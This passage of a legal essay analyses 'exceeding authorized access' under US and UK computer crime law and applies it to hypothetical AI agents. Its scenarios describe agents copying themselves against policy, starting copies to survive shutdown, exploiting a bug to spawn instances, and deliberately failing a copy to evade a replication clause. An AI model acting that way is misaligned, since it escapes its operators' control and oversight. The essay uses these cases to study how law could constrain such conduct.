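Two judges dissented in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Nosal*. Their strongest point was that the charge against Nosal required an intent to defraud, which an employee playing sudoku at work doesn't have. They also quoted the court's own precedent, *Brekka*, which describes someone allowed to use a computer "for certain purposes" who goes beyond them as having exceeded authorized access. Nosal's helpers fit that description well. The majority could answer the point about fraud only by saying that a phrase should keep one meaning throughout a statute. That principle is sound, but Congress could have avoided the problem by requiring fraud in both offenses.

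*Nosal I* supports the code-based reading less firmly than lawyers on both sides have sometimes claimed. Kozinski described hacking as getting past technological barriers, but the decision rests on a distinction between limits on access and limits on use. An employer can limit access with words alone, for instance by telling staff to stay out of the payroll folder. The opinion does not settle whether an employee who then opens the folder, which is unlocked, has committed a crime.

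Another difficulty with the code-based reading is that the computer's code allows any attack that succeeds. The finger program, for example, did run Morris's instructions. To call that a bypass, a judge has to know what the program's designers or owner intended, and cannot determine that from the code alone. Judges also have to decide what counts as a barrier. A password clearly does, but the answer is less obvious for a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, a block on one network address that a user can evade by switching to another, or a usage limit that resets when the user opens a new account.

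### Social norms

The trial judge in the *Explorica* case had used a version of the norms-based reading. He held that access was unauthorized if it was not "in line with the reasonable expectations" of the website's owner and its ordinary users. He thought Explorica should have known that EF's site was not open for copying, because it carried a copyright notice and invited people with questions to contact the company. He also noted that the scraper worked far faster than the site's designers had expected any visitor to. On appeal, Coffin avoided the question by relying on the confidentiality agreement.

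The First Circuit returned to the reasonable expectations test when Zefer, the firm that built the scraper, brought its own appeal. In *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Zefer Corporation* (Boudin, 2003), the court left the injunction in place but rejected the test as imprecise and "litigation-spawning", according to E-TIPS's *US Court of Appeals Upholds Injunction Against Website Scraper Tools* (2003). A website owner could easily state what it forbade, so the court chose written limits for the sake of certainty. Six years later, *Drew* showed that written limits could also be very uncertain.

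Kerr gave the norms-based reading a more careful defense in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). He observed that the law of physical trespass also leaves permission largely undefined, and that people manage because they share an understanding of places and how to enter them. They know without a posted rule that a customer may walk through a shop's front door during business hours but may not climb in through a back window, and that entering a private house requires a better reason. Kerr argued that computer crime statutes work the same way, so courts cannot avoid judgments about norms and should make them openly.

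For the web, his answer was close to the rule he had proposed in 2003. Publishing a page invites the public to read it, and access becomes unauthorized only when someone gets past a requirement to prove who they are, such as a login. He considered terms of use and IP address blocks too weak to close a site to the public. His reasoning matters as much as the rule. The password is now important because people understand it as a closed door, and a different understanding could apply to a different kind of system.

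This reading is most obviously weak where technology is new. Norms about shops formed over centuries, but a court may have to judge a practice that is two years old and on which owners and users disagree. Kerr recognized that the norms of computer use were unsettled, and he wanted judges to choose the best rule while customs developed. A defendant could reasonably object that the judge chose the rule after the conduct. This reading therefore has the same notice problem as the contract-based one, except that the defendant has no document to consult.

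### Consent as a fact and consent in law

James Grimmelmann, another law professor, thought much of this debate was misdirected. In *Consenting to Computer Use* (2016) he argued that authorization is a question of consent, because it concerns what an owner allows more than what a user does. Drawing on the legal theorist Peter Westen, he separated factual consent from legal consent. Factual consent is what the owner has actually agreed to, as far as a reasonable user could tell from the owner's words, conduct and software. Legal consent is what a court will treat as agreement. A court may disregard factual consent obtained by fraud, or attribute consent to an owner who never gave it.

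This distinction helps explain why the judges in these cases often agreed about the facts but reached opposite results. No one disputed that the Social Security Administration objected to Rodriguez's searches or that MySpace objected to fake profiles, so factual consent was missing in both cases. The Eleventh Circuit treated its absence as decisive, while Judge Wu refused to let it define a crime. In *Citrin*, the company had consented to Citrin's use of the laptop and had not withdrawn that consent, since it did not know what he was doing, but Posner held that the consent had lapsed in law.

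Each of the four readings can then serve as evidence of factual consent, since written terms, passwords, the purpose of a job and common custom all help show what an owner agreed to. They conflict when someone proposes one of them as the sole legal test. Grimmelmann's approach leaves open which reading to use, and a judge still needs policy reasons, such as fair notice or protecting employers, to decide which kinds of missing consent deserve punishment.

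### The split among the courts

By 2020 the federal appeals courts were divided over whether people with valid access broke the law by violating limits on the purpose or manner of use. The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits treated some misuse of valid access as a violation. The Fifth Circuit joined this group in *United States v. John* (2010), which Midpage summarizes as holding that using information to commit a crime may exceed authorized access. The Ninth Circuit read the law more narrowly, and the Fourth followed in 2012, the Second in 2015 and the Sixth in 2020.

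Because courts disagreed, people who had done nearly the same thing fared very differently. In *United States v. Valle* (2015), the Second Circuit reversed the CFAA conviction of a New York police officer who had looked up a woman in a police database with no official reason. Rodriguez had gone to prison for the same kind of search. The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *Van Buren* (2021), siding with the courts that had read the statute more narrowly.

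### A second copy on the same account

Suppose a company rents computing power from a cloud provider and gives an AI agent credentials for the account. An employee tells the agent to sort a large archive by Friday. On Wednesday, with less than half the work done, the agent starts a second copy of itself on the same account, and the two finish on time. The agent's credentials allow it to start new machines, and the account has no limit on their number. The company's written policy forbids agents to start copies of themselves without approval. Assume for simplicity that the law would judge the agent's act as if an employee had done it with the same credentials.

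The code-based reading is the simplest to apply. The access was authorized because the agent used its own credentials for something they allowed, and the policy is a matter between the company and its staff.

Under the contract-based reading, the second copy probably exceeded the agent's permission. *Explorica* supports this well, because the defendants there were at fault for how they collected information that was open to them anyway. *Rodriguez* supports it less well, because the rule he broke limited the reasons for which staff could obtain information, and the agent had a good business reason to read the archive. A court would also want to know whether anyone had shown the policy to the agent or the employee. A line in a staff handbook that never appeared in the agent's instructions is more like MySpace's terms than a daily banner.

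The agency-based reading probably leads to the opposite result, because Posner's test depends on disloyalty and the agent broke a rule to finish its employer's work. A lawyer for the company could reply that even a loyal agent has no authority to do what its principal has forbidden. That is good agency law, but it makes the written policy decisive and so turns the argument into a contract-based one.

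The norms-based answer is uncertain. Engineers routinely add machines to meet a deadline, so arguably the agent did something ordinary. Others would say that copying itself is different from renting more capacity, and that nobody should assume a system has permission to do it. Kerr's rule for public websites helps little here, because the agent was already inside a private account.

Small changes in the facts produce different disagreements. In the table, each row after the first changes the original example.

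| Facts | Contract-based | Agency-based | Code-based | Norms-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | Probably unauthorized | Probably authorized | Authorized | Uncertain |
| The company has no written policy | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized | Probably authorized |
| The agent starts the copy in order to survive a shutdown | Probably unauthorized | Unauthorized | Authorized | Probably unauthorized |
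| The company has no policy, but the account allows one copy and the agent exploits a bug to start another | Authorized | Probably authorized | Unauthorized | Probably unauthorized |

The third row is the most serious problem for the code-based reading. It involves an agent trying to avoid a shutdown, which is the main worry behind replication clauses, and the agent never meets a technical barrier. The agency-based reading handles this case best, but it requires a court to find that the agent had turned against the company's interests, which was hard to judge even in Citrin's case, where there was an erased laptop as evidence.

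### What "explicit" settles

A requirement of "explicit human approval" would remove the disagreement in the original example because it rules out implied permission. Nobody told the agent it could copy itself, and the open account, the engineers' habits and the agent's loyal purpose would not count as explicit approval.

The four readings diverge again once somebody approves something. Suppose the employee had told the agent to "use whatever resources you need". That permission is explicit, but it does not mention copies. On the contract-based reading, the written policy might limit it, particularly if the employee had no power to waive the policy. A defender of the code-based reading could argue that an administrator had deliberately given the agent's credentials the power to start machines, and that a permission recorded in the account's settings is as explicit as a sentence. Whether "resources"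 includes another copy of the agent depends partly on how engineers use the word, which is a question about norms. On the agency-based reading, even an approval that named copies could end if the agent secretly wanted the copy for its own purposes.

In *Citrin*, the court faced this problem with a written permission. Citrin's contract allowed him to "return or destroy" data when he left, and he destroyed it. Posner thought the clause was unlikely to cover files that the company had not duplicated and would have wanted to keep. He suggested it was meant to stop departing employees from spreading confidential information, or perhaps to spare the company a pile of useless data. Reading a permission by its purpose protects those who grant it, since they cannot foresee every abuse, but someone who does what the words allow may still have acted without permission.

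In Grimmelmann's terms, "explicit" is a requirement about factual consent, because it specifies how the approver must express agreement. It does not settle legal questions such as whether an approval counts if the agent obtained it with a misleading explanation. If an agent tells its supervisor that it needs "a helper" and the supervisor types "yes", the approval is explicit, but a court would still have to decide whether the supervisor had agreed to a second copy of the agent.

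## Exceeding authorization after Van Buren

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court case that now governs what it means to exceed authorized access, arose from a single search of a police database. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a personal loan. Albo recorded the request and told the sheriff's office that Van Buren was trying to shake him down. The FBI then had Albo test how far Van Buren would go for money by offering him about $5,000 to look up a woman's license plate. Albo said he had met her at a strip club and wanted to be sure she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren logged in from his patrol car with his own valid credentials, found an entry the FBI had created, and told Albo he had information to share.

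Van Buren's department allowed officers to search the database only for law enforcement. It had trained him not to use the database for an improper purpose, defined as "any personal use", so he knew he was breaking the rule. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction, in line with its earlier decision in *Rodriguez*. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority, and Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito.

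### The majority's argument

The two sides agreed that Van Buren had accessed the computer with authorization, that he had obtained information from it, and that his job gave him a right to obtain license-plate information from the database. They disagreed about whether he was, in the words of the statutory definition, "entitled so to obtain" this record.

Barrett began with the word "so", which refers back to a manner already described. The only manner the definition describes is using a computer that one is authorized to access. The question is then whether the person had a right to obtain the information by using that computer. On Barrett's reading, an employee with access to Folder Y but not Folder X can take information from Y for any reason without violating the CFAA, but violates it by taking information from X.

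The government read "so" to cover limits on the circumstances of each search, as long as the owner had "specifically and explicitly" communicated them. An employee allowed to open Folder Y to prepare for a meeting might then break the law by opening it to write a résumé for a competitor. Barrett objected that "so" should refer to something already stated in the statute, whereas these limits could come from a private contract or anywhere else. She also found no basis in the text for requiring the limits to be explicit. The replication clauses, by contrast, include the word "explicit."

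The government mainly replied that Barrett's reading made the word "so" superfluous. She answered with the example of an employee who may request paper personnel files from human resources but may not open the electronic ones. Without "so", that employee could download the files and claim to be entitled to the information. Including the word rules out this defense, because the employee must then be entitled to obtain the information by computer.

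Barrett then considered how the two parts of the offense fit together. The ban on access without authorization covers outsiders, and the ban on exceeding authorized access covers insiders who enter a part of the computer that is closed to them. She applied the same test to both, a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" into whether the person can enter. This test matched the technical meaning of "access" as entry to a system or part of one. The government applied it to the computer but considered purpose for the information inside. It could not explain why Congress would forbid people to obtain information for an improper purpose but allow them to enter the computer for the same purpose.

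Barrett found further support in the definitions of "damage" and "loss", which determine what a victim can recover in a civil suit. She read both as concerned with technological harm to computers and data. These remedies suit the usual consequences of hacking, such as corrupted files, but fit poorly with a search like Van Buren's, which harmed neither the data nor the database.

Barrett also relied on the history of the wording. The 1984 law applied to people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". Congress removed the reference to purposes in 1986, and she presumed that it had meant to change the law.

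Barrett's last argument, like Kozinski's in *Nosal I*, was that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people, from employees who read the news at work to users who broke a website's terms. The government suggested that other words in the statute might limit its power to prosecute, but did not commit to any such limit. Its 2014 charging policy stated only that a prosecution for breaking website terms "may not be warranted".

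Barrett added that the government's reading would make guilt depend on how an employer phrased its policy. One police department might forbid officers to use a database for private purposes, while another might forbid them to use information from the database for private purposes. The two departments would probably mean the same thing, but the government accepted that the Act covers improper access but not later misuse, so only officers who broke the first department's rule would be criminals.

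### The dissent's answer from property law

Thomas accepted Barrett's account of "so" and based his dissent on the word "entitled". He argued that people are entitled to do something only when the proper grounds exist. An employee may pull the alarm in a fire but not to delay a meeting, and a valet may drive a customer's car to a parking space but not take it for a joyride. Van Buren had no law enforcement purpose, so in Thomas's view he had no right to obtain the record, by computer or otherwise.

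Property law has long treated permission this way. Thomas took an example from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A neighbor who has a landowner's permission to draw water from a spring for personal use trespasses by entering to fetch water for someone the landowner has refused. A police officer who may spend department money on police expenses commits embezzlement by keeping it. A technician who may recover data from a celebrity's computer has no right to copy the photographs on it for the press.

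Barrett replied that Congress had not used common-law terms in the definition, and that it had passed the computer crime law because older laws did not work well against hackers. Thomas answered that those laws had failed because they usually required physical entry or the victim's loss of the property. Congress needed to remove those two obstacles, but could do so without abandoning the rule that permission depends on circumstances. Thomas has the stronger argument, because the difficulty of applying theft law to copied data does not mean that permission to use the data cannot be limited to a purpose.

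Thomas also disputed the idea that a gate, once open, stays open. In his example, an employee who handles sensitive defense information may normally log in away from the office, but lacks authorization to log in from a country with untrustworthy networks if the employer has said not to. He thought judges have to consider the circumstances that "cause the gates to move".

The majority's test has odd results when an employer allows even one exception. Thomas imagined a credit-card company that forbids an employee to look at customers' purchases. The employee breaks the law if he looks up his ex-wife's purchases. But if the company lets him look at purchases when an account shows signs of fraud, he no longer breaks this law by looking up hers. Under the same test, a scientist with access to blueprints for atomic weapons could obtain them for an unfriendly country without exceeding authorized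 access, but an employee who opened a forbidden games folder to play solitaire would commit a crime. Barrett did not respond to the scientist example.

Thomas was less convincing about ordinary computer users. He suggested that the intent requirement might protect people who believed their employer tolerated their conduct, and he noted that the basic offense is only a misdemeanor. But as Barrett pointed out, someone who knows the policy and pays a bill at work anyway has broken it intentionally. Thomas's reading of the 1986 amendment is more plausible. A park that changes its sign from "no unleashed dogs" to "no dogs" still bans unleashed dogs. Similarly, Congress may have removed the word "purposes" to add limits on time and manner to the existing limits on purpose.

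### What counts as a gate

Orin Kerr, who had urged the Court to adopt a code-based test, said in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that under the ruling a person must "bypass a gate that is down" to violate the CFAA. In footnote 8, Barrett, writing for the Court, left open whether only technological limits count as gates or "limits contained in contracts or policies" do too.

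Like *Nosal I*, the footnote therefore leaves open whether an employee exceeds authorized access by opening an unlocked payroll folder that the employer has told staff never to open. If the employer instead allows staff to open the folder only for payroll work, the rule limits their purpose. An employee who opens it out of curiosity is in Van Buren's position and has not exceeded authorized access.

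The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that footnote 8 should not let website owners create crimes by rewording their terms of service. It relied on Barrett's refusal to let guilt depend on how an employer phrased its policy. This argument works well against a purpose limit disguised as a ban on access. It is less helpful with the payroll folder, because an employer that bans its staff from the folder altogether is not disguising a purpose limit.

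### The 2022 charging policy

The Department of Justice revised its policy on CFAA charges on 19 May 2022, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. Under the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its lawyers, prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if "computer code or configuration" divides the computer into separate areas, such as folders or user accounts. The defendant must have been allowed into some areas and unconditionally barred from others, and must have entered a barred area knowing the facts that made the entry unauthorized. Prosecution must also serve the department's enforcement goals.

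This appears to adopt the code-based reading. But the comment that follows makes a narrow exception for policies that prohibit a person from opening a particular file or folder under any circumstances. The ban on the unlocked payroll folder might therefore be enough for a prosecutor who relied on the comment, even though it would fail the condition about code or configuration. The department did settle the question of purpose by saying it will not bring a case on the theory that a policy allowed someone to open a file only under certain conditions.

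The department also will not argue that a contract automatically ended a user's permission once the user took a certain action or a certain condition was met. An owner who later expressly withdraws permission is in a stronger position.

The policy replaced the one from 2014 that had not reassured Barrett. In its announcement, the Department of Justice listed conduct that would not justify federal charges, including checking sports scores at work and embellishing a dating profile. Judges had worried about almost the same examples since before *Nosal I*, a decade earlier. However, the policy gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and Mondaq noted that it does not affect civil suits, so employers and website owners can still sue over conduct that the department has promised not to prosecute.

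### Workplace policies in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*

The Third Circuit had to decide how much workplace policies matter after *Van Buren* in a dispute over a borrowed password. In January 2021, Nicole Durenleau, a compliance manager at the debt-collection firm National Recovery Agency (NRA), was at home with COVID and had no work laptop. One of the firm's state licenses had expired, and NRA had until the end of the day to pay a $250 fine and renew it without a hearing. Durenleau could not remember the licensing website's password, which was in a spreadsheet she could not open from home.

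Durenleau called Jamie Badaczewski, a friend in the marketing department, and gave her the login for her own NRA account. Badaczewski logged in as Durenleau, opened the spreadsheet and passed on the password. By the afternoon the firm had solved the licensing problem. The next day Badaczewski logged in again and emailed the whole spreadsheet to Durenleau's personal and work addresses. Judge Thomas Ambro described these events in the opinion attached to NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025).

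The women had broken written rules against sharing passwords and impersonating other users. After both left the firm, NRA sued them under the CFAA, and they sued in return over sexual harassment and retaliation. Ambro held that the CFAA "does not turn these workplace-policy infractions into federal crimes". According to Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025), the court's first opinion, in August, held that employees with legitimate access did not violate the Act by breaking computer-use policies unless there was "evidence of code-based hacking". The Third Circuit replaced that opinion on 7 October with *NRA Group, LLC v. Durenleau* (2025), without changing the outcome. In the new opinion, as quoted in NRA's application, Ambro wrote that "the gates were up", even though NRA's policies were like road signs telling the women to turn around.

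NRA complained that the Third Circuit had decided the question that footnote 8 left open. It also pointed out that Ambro had emphasized the women's innocent purpose, although purpose is irrelevant under *Van Buren*. This is a fair criticism of the reasoning, because if a corrupt motive cannot make authorized access criminal, a helpful motive should not excuse unauthorized access.

Badaczewski's position was harder to defend than Durenleau's. She had permission to use NRA's systems, but only Durenleau had given her permission to use Durenleau's account, and the firm had forbidden Durenleau to share it. The account also had a technical barrier, which Badaczewski got past by using the genuine password. Mondaq's *Gates Down* summarizes the amended decision as protecting employees who access systems they are permitted to access, even for improper purposes or against company policy. On that broad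 view, her general permission as an employee was enough. A narrower view would treat each account as a separate area with its own gate, as the Justice Manual does in its example of a user who enters someone else's account.

Employers still have remedies after the ruling. IPWatchdog's *Third Circuit Narrows Scope of CFAA and DTSA Claims Against Former Employees* (2025) quotes a passage from the August opinion in which the court mentioned breach of contract, fraud and negligence as other possible claims. An employer can therefore enforce its purpose limits without making them part of a criminal statute.

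NRA asked the Supreme Court to suspend the decision while it sought review. Justice Alito refused on 28 January 2026 in *NRA Group, LLC, Applicant v. Nicole Durenleau, et al* (2026). The Court declined to hear the case on 30 March, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). Declining a case sets no precedent, so the question in footnote 8 remains unresolved nationally. In *Vox Marketing Group v. Prodigy Promos*, a 2021 case that NRA cited, a federal court in Utah found nothing in *Van Buren* to suggest that access is unauthorized only when someone hacks a password.

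### Loss without technical harm

Lower courts have also disagreed about Barrett's remarks on damage and loss. In the Tenth Circuit's *Moxie Pest Control (Utah), LLC v. Nielsen* (2026), two companies competed to hire college students as door-to-door salespeople. According to Moxie, an executive at its rival Aptive offered employees $1,000 for Moxie's confidential sales figures. Kyle Nielsen, Aptive's sales president, then gave a man $2,000 and a pair of Nike sneakers to join Moxie and hand over his username and password. Nielsen used the login to copy the figures repeatedly.

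Moxie said it had spent more than $5,000 finding out who had done this and how. The trial judge dismissed the CFAA claim because the intrusion had not harmed Moxie's data or systems, and he understood *Van Buren* to limit loss to the cost of technological harm. The Tenth Circuit reversed on 21 January 2026. The statute defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim" and gives the cost of responding to an offense as an example. The judges treated Barrett's comments on loss in *Van Buren* as dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed to decide the case and do not bind other courts. They held that the cost of identifying an intruder counts as loss, but the cost of finding out how a competitor used the stolen information does not.

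*Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called the Tenth Circuit's decision the first appeals ruling to squarely reject the technological-harm requirement. Trial courts in the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits have increasingly required plaintiffs to connect their investigations to harm to data or systems, while those in the Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh have been less inclined to do so. The Tenth Circuit acknowledged that the Ninth had taken a stricter view in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*.

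*Moxie* does not change the test for authorization, since Aptive did not dispute the violation at that stage. But it weakens one of Barrett's supporting arguments. If loss includes the cost of investigating an intrusion that did no harm, the definition could also fit the cost of investigating an officer's misuse of a database. The Tenth Circuit avoided a direct conflict by distinguishing what violates the Act from what a victim can recover after a violation. Barrett's other arguments do not depend on this point.

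*Moxie* could help the owner of a computer on which an AI agent has made an unauthorized copy that causes no damage. In the Tenth Circuit, the owner could count the cost of tracing how the agent got in. The owner would still have to prove unauthorized access, so the ruling would not help against an agent that had permission to be there.

### Authentication as the test

In footnote 9, Barrett hinted at one possible definition of a gate. When Congress wrote the current definition of exceeding authorized access in 1986, it also banned trafficking in passwords "through which a computer may be accessed without authorization". Barrett quoted the law professor Patricia Bellia's view that this ban concerns authentication, which is how a computer checks who a user is. Authorization in this sense depends on whether the user's credentials open the gate. According to an article on the legal website Lawfare,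 the footnote suggests that the whole test might rest on authentication.

This would be close to Kerr's proposed rule for websites, under which a login requirement closes a page to the public. EFF (2025) took a related position in a court brief, arguing that access to a private website is unauthorized only when someone bypasses a technical restriction. It added that the rule of lenity counts against basing liability on an owner's purely verbal withdrawal of permission.

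An authentication test would spare judges from deciding whether a puzzle or a usage limit is a gate, but a correct password does not prove permission. Nielsen and Badaczewski both used a working password that its holder had willingly given them, yet only Nielsen's conduct seems a clear violation. The obvious difference is that Moxie had given Nielsen no permission at all, while NRA had let Badaczewski onto its systems. A judge who relies on that difference is considering what the owner allowed as well as whether the password worked.

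The table shows how each source would probably treat four kinds of limit.

| Limit on the user | *Van Buren* | 2022 charging policy | *Durenleau* | Authentication test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own login cannot open the folder | A gate | A gate | A gate | A gate |
| The folder is unlocked, but a written rule bans the user from it completely | Left open | Unclear | Probably not a gate | Not a gate |
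| A written rule allows the user to open the folder only for work | Not a gate | Not a gate | Not a gate | Not a gate |
| An employee uses a colleague's login with the colleague's consent, against company rules | Not addressed | Probably a gate | Not a gate on the facts of the case | Unclear |

### A backup copy that keeps working

Suppose a company gives an AI agent two weeks to move its customer records to a new database. The agent may store copies of itself for backup, and it may start a stored copy if the running one fails. Its credentials allow both. The agent finishes on time, but just before it shuts down, it starts one of the stored copies, which keeps editing customer records. No running copy has failed, and nobody has asked for more work. Assume again that the law would judge the agent as it would an employee.

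Under the gates test, the agent did not exceed its authorization. The company had given it access to the computer, the backup storage and the customer records, and had permitted it to start stored copies. The agent gave the same command that it could properly have given after a crash a day earlier. Van Buren likewise ran a search that he could have run for a police investigation.

A broad answer to the question in footnote 8 would not help the company much. The company's rule that the agent may start a copy only after a failure depends on circumstances, like the rule Van Buren broke. A complete ban on starting stored copies could more plausibly count as a gate, but it would make the backups useless. Thomas's problem with the single exception applies here, because once the company lets the agent start a copy for one good reason, the test cannot distinguish that from starting one for a bad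 reason. Prosecutors also would not argue that the agent's permission expired automatically when it finished the task, because the 2022 policy rules out that theory.

A rule about purpose easily covers the case, because the agent used its access, in the 1984 law's words, "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". Thomas could compare the agent to a valet who parks the car as instructed and then takes it out for a drive.

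The case is also difficult under a replication clause that requires only a human's explicit approval of the copy. The company approved storing the copies and running them in some situations. If approval works like an open gate, allowing use whatever the purpose, the agent has complied with the clause. To find a breach, a court would have to read the approval as limited to recovery from a failure.

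### Whether purpose limits can be predictable

The main objection to adding a purpose limit is that American courts tried such limits and abandoned them. People who had made similar searches fared very differently in different parts of the country, and millions of others could not be sure their ordinary habits were legal. Lawmakers should take that record seriously, but the idea of purpose did not cause all of the trouble.

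Much of the uncertainty was about whether purpose limits counted at all, because Congress had removed the word "purposes" and left judges to argue over "so" and "entitled". The purposes themselves were often clear; nobody thought Van Buren had searched the database for police work. A replication clause that expressly limited each approval to its stated purpose would avoid the argument over whether purpose matters.

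Van Buren's concern about ordinary conduct is weaker for a rule that applies only to copying, because such a rule would not affect employees who read the news at work. But cloud services routinely start and stop instances, and if each instance had to match the exact purpose of an approval, engineers could break the rule as easily as office workers broke computer-use policies.

Barrett's point about wording applies more directly. If each company defines its own permitted purposes, one might allow copies "for backup" and another "for business continuity", and the same act could be lawful at one and unlawful at the other. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by listing permitted purposes, such as replacing a failed instance, in the clause, though companies would still word their own approvals differently.

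An agent's purpose would often be harder to prove than Van Buren's, since he had accepted an offer of money from an FBI informant. The agent in the example might have started the copy to avoid being shut down, or because it had noticed errors in the records and considered them part of the job. Investigators could examine its logs, but the agent's own explanation might not show what caused its behavior.

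Drafters could avoid some of this by regulating what a copy does and when it runs. For example, a clause might allow a stored copy to run only in place of a failed one, and only until the task ends. A log could show whether both conditions held. The company could also set the agent's credentials to expire when the task ends. A copy that kept working would then have to bypass a technical barrier, which would bring it within the gates test.

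These rules still depend on someone deciding when the task is over, and an instruction such as "move the records and fix any problems" has no clear end. They could also miss deliberate evasion. An agent that made its own running copy fail before the deadline and then started a replacement would meet both conditions, and only an inquiry into its purpose would reveal the evasion.

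## The UK rule on consent to a kind of access

After *Van Buren*, an American employee who is allowed to open a file can open it for any reason without violating the CFAA. By contrast, the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* requires a person who does not control a program or data to have consent to the particular kind of access involved. The Act lists copying a program and running it as separate kinds of access, so someone whom the owner allows to run a program may commit a crime by copying it.

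### How the Act defines access and consent

The basic offense, in section 1, requires intent to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorized. A person commits it by causing a computer to perform any function with that intent and knowledge, so a failed password guess is enough. The main American offense, by contrast, requires the intruder to obtain information. The UK offense does not require the person to have a particular program or computer in mind, so it covers someone who writes a worm without knowing which machines it will reach.

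Under section 17(2), a person secures access to a program or data by altering or erasing it, copying or moving it to another storage medium or another location on the same one, using it, or having it output, for instance on a screen. Causing a program to run counts as using it under section 17(3).

This list covers both meanings of "copy" in the AI replication clauses. Someone who duplicates a model's weights on another server copies data, and someone who starts another instance uses a program, even if no new file is created. Neither act has to damage anything, so the Act's wording already covers harmless copying that falls outside the American damage offense.

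The person does not need to break into a remote computer either. In a case from the early 1990s, a man typed commands into a supplier's computer to get a discount he was not entitled to. His lawyer argued that the Act applied only to people who use one computer to enter another, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because Parliament had written "any computer" and not "any other computer". The CPS's *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, therefore treats the offender's own computer as one that can perform the function.

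Under section 17(5), access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and does not have consent to that kind of access from someone who is. The consent must be to access "by him", so it covers only the person to whom it is given. In the *Durenleau* case, a compliance manager lent her login to a friend in another department. Under the British definition, her agreement would have counted as consent only if the firm had entitled her to decide who used the account.

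Whose consent matters therefore depends on the word "entitled", which Parliament did not define. Part of the High Court's decision in *Szilard Bellencs v Hungary* (2023) depended on this missing definition. Hungary wanted to extradite Bellencs for several offenses, including copying commercial software to a hard disk and using it without paying. England could extradite him for that conduct only if it would also have been a crime there.

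Mrs Justice Heather Williams held that Hungary had not shown this. Nobody knew how Bellencs had obtained the programs. A friend who had bought them might have let him copy them, and that friend could be the person entitled to control access. She found it unclear whether a copyright owner is entitled to control access to a copy that belongs to someone else, and she did not decide whether one ever could be.

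The same uncertainty would affect AI models whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a developer publishes a model under a license that forbids users from letting it copy itself, and a user lets it do so on his own machines. The user has a good argument that he, not the developer, is entitled to control access to files on his own disks. The developer might still sue him for breaking the license, but *Bellencs* would be little help to a prosecutor.

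### Knowledge and recklessness

Section 1 requires a person to know that the access is unauthorized, so someone who should have realized it but did not is innocent under that section. This gives people some of the protection Judge Wu wanted for website users in *Drew*, since someone who has never read a site's terms does not know that a visit breaks them.

Section 3 applies to any unauthorized "act in relation to a computer" by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation, hinder access to programs or data, or make data less reliable, or who is reckless about those results. Temporary impairment is enough. Under section 17(8), an act is unauthorized unless the person doing it has responsibility for the computer and is entitled to decide whether it may be done, or has consent from someone who does.

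Recklessness is enough for the harm, but the prosecutor must still prove that the person knew the act was unauthorized. Morris would probably have been guilty under this rule, because he knew that he had no permission on the machines he infected and that extra copies of his worm could slow them down. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction without requiring any mental state for the damage.

Section 3 also partly fills a gap in the CFAA, which does not cover an engineer with a valid cloud account whose agent accidentally overloads the service with helpers. Under section 3, a valid account is not enough, because the provider must have consented to the act itself, and doing an act includes causing it to be done. An engineer who knew that the provider capped the number of instances and took the risk anyway could be guilty, but one who honestly thought there was no cap would not be, however careless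 he was about the load.

The table sets out the mental states for the Act's five offenses.

| Section | Conduct | Must the person know it is unauthorized? | Further mental state | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function | Yes | Intent to secure access | 2 years |
| 2 | A section 1 offense | Yes | Intent to commit or assist a serious further crime | 5 years |
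| 3 | An unauthorized act in relation to a computer | Yes | Intent to impair, or recklessness about it | 10 years |
| 3ZA | An unauthorized act that causes serious damage or a significant risk of it | Yes | Intent to cause serious damage, or recklessness about it | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining tools for sections 1, 3 or 3ZA | Not stated | Intent that someone use the tool for an offense; for suppliers, a belief that this is likely is enough | 2 years |

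Section 3ZA, in force since 2015, is the closest of these to what supporters of replication clauses fear. It covers acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security in any country. A person who knowingly released an AI system onto other people's machines, and so put a power grid at risk, could be guilty even if the grid never failed. But the act must be unauthorized, so a company that copies its own dangerous system on its own computers, with its own approval, commits no offense under this section.

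### From *Bignell* to *Allison*

The British courts first answered the question about private searches much as the US Supreme Court later did in *Van Buren*. Paul Bignell and Victoria Parker were police constables and lovers who wanted information about the new boyfriend of Bignell's wife. The Independent reported that they made six checks on the boyfriend's two cars through the Police National Computer. They told the police's computer operators to run the searches rather than typing them in themselves.

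A magistrate convicted both constables under section 1, but the Crown Court overturned the convictions. In 1997 the Divisional Court, a panel of High Court judges, agreed with the Crown Court. The officers had used the computer "at an authorised level, but for an unauthorised purpose", in the words of the law report in The Independent, and the court held that this was not an offense under section 1. The judges thought the right charge would have been under data protection law.

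Mr Justice Astill reasoned that Parliament had passed the Act to stop people from breaking into computer systems, which the constables had not done. He also relied on an odd reading of the definition. According to the case summary *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell and Another*, he treated "control" as a noun, so that "entitled to control access" described a kind of access that the officers had. The phrase naturally refers to a power to decide who gets access.

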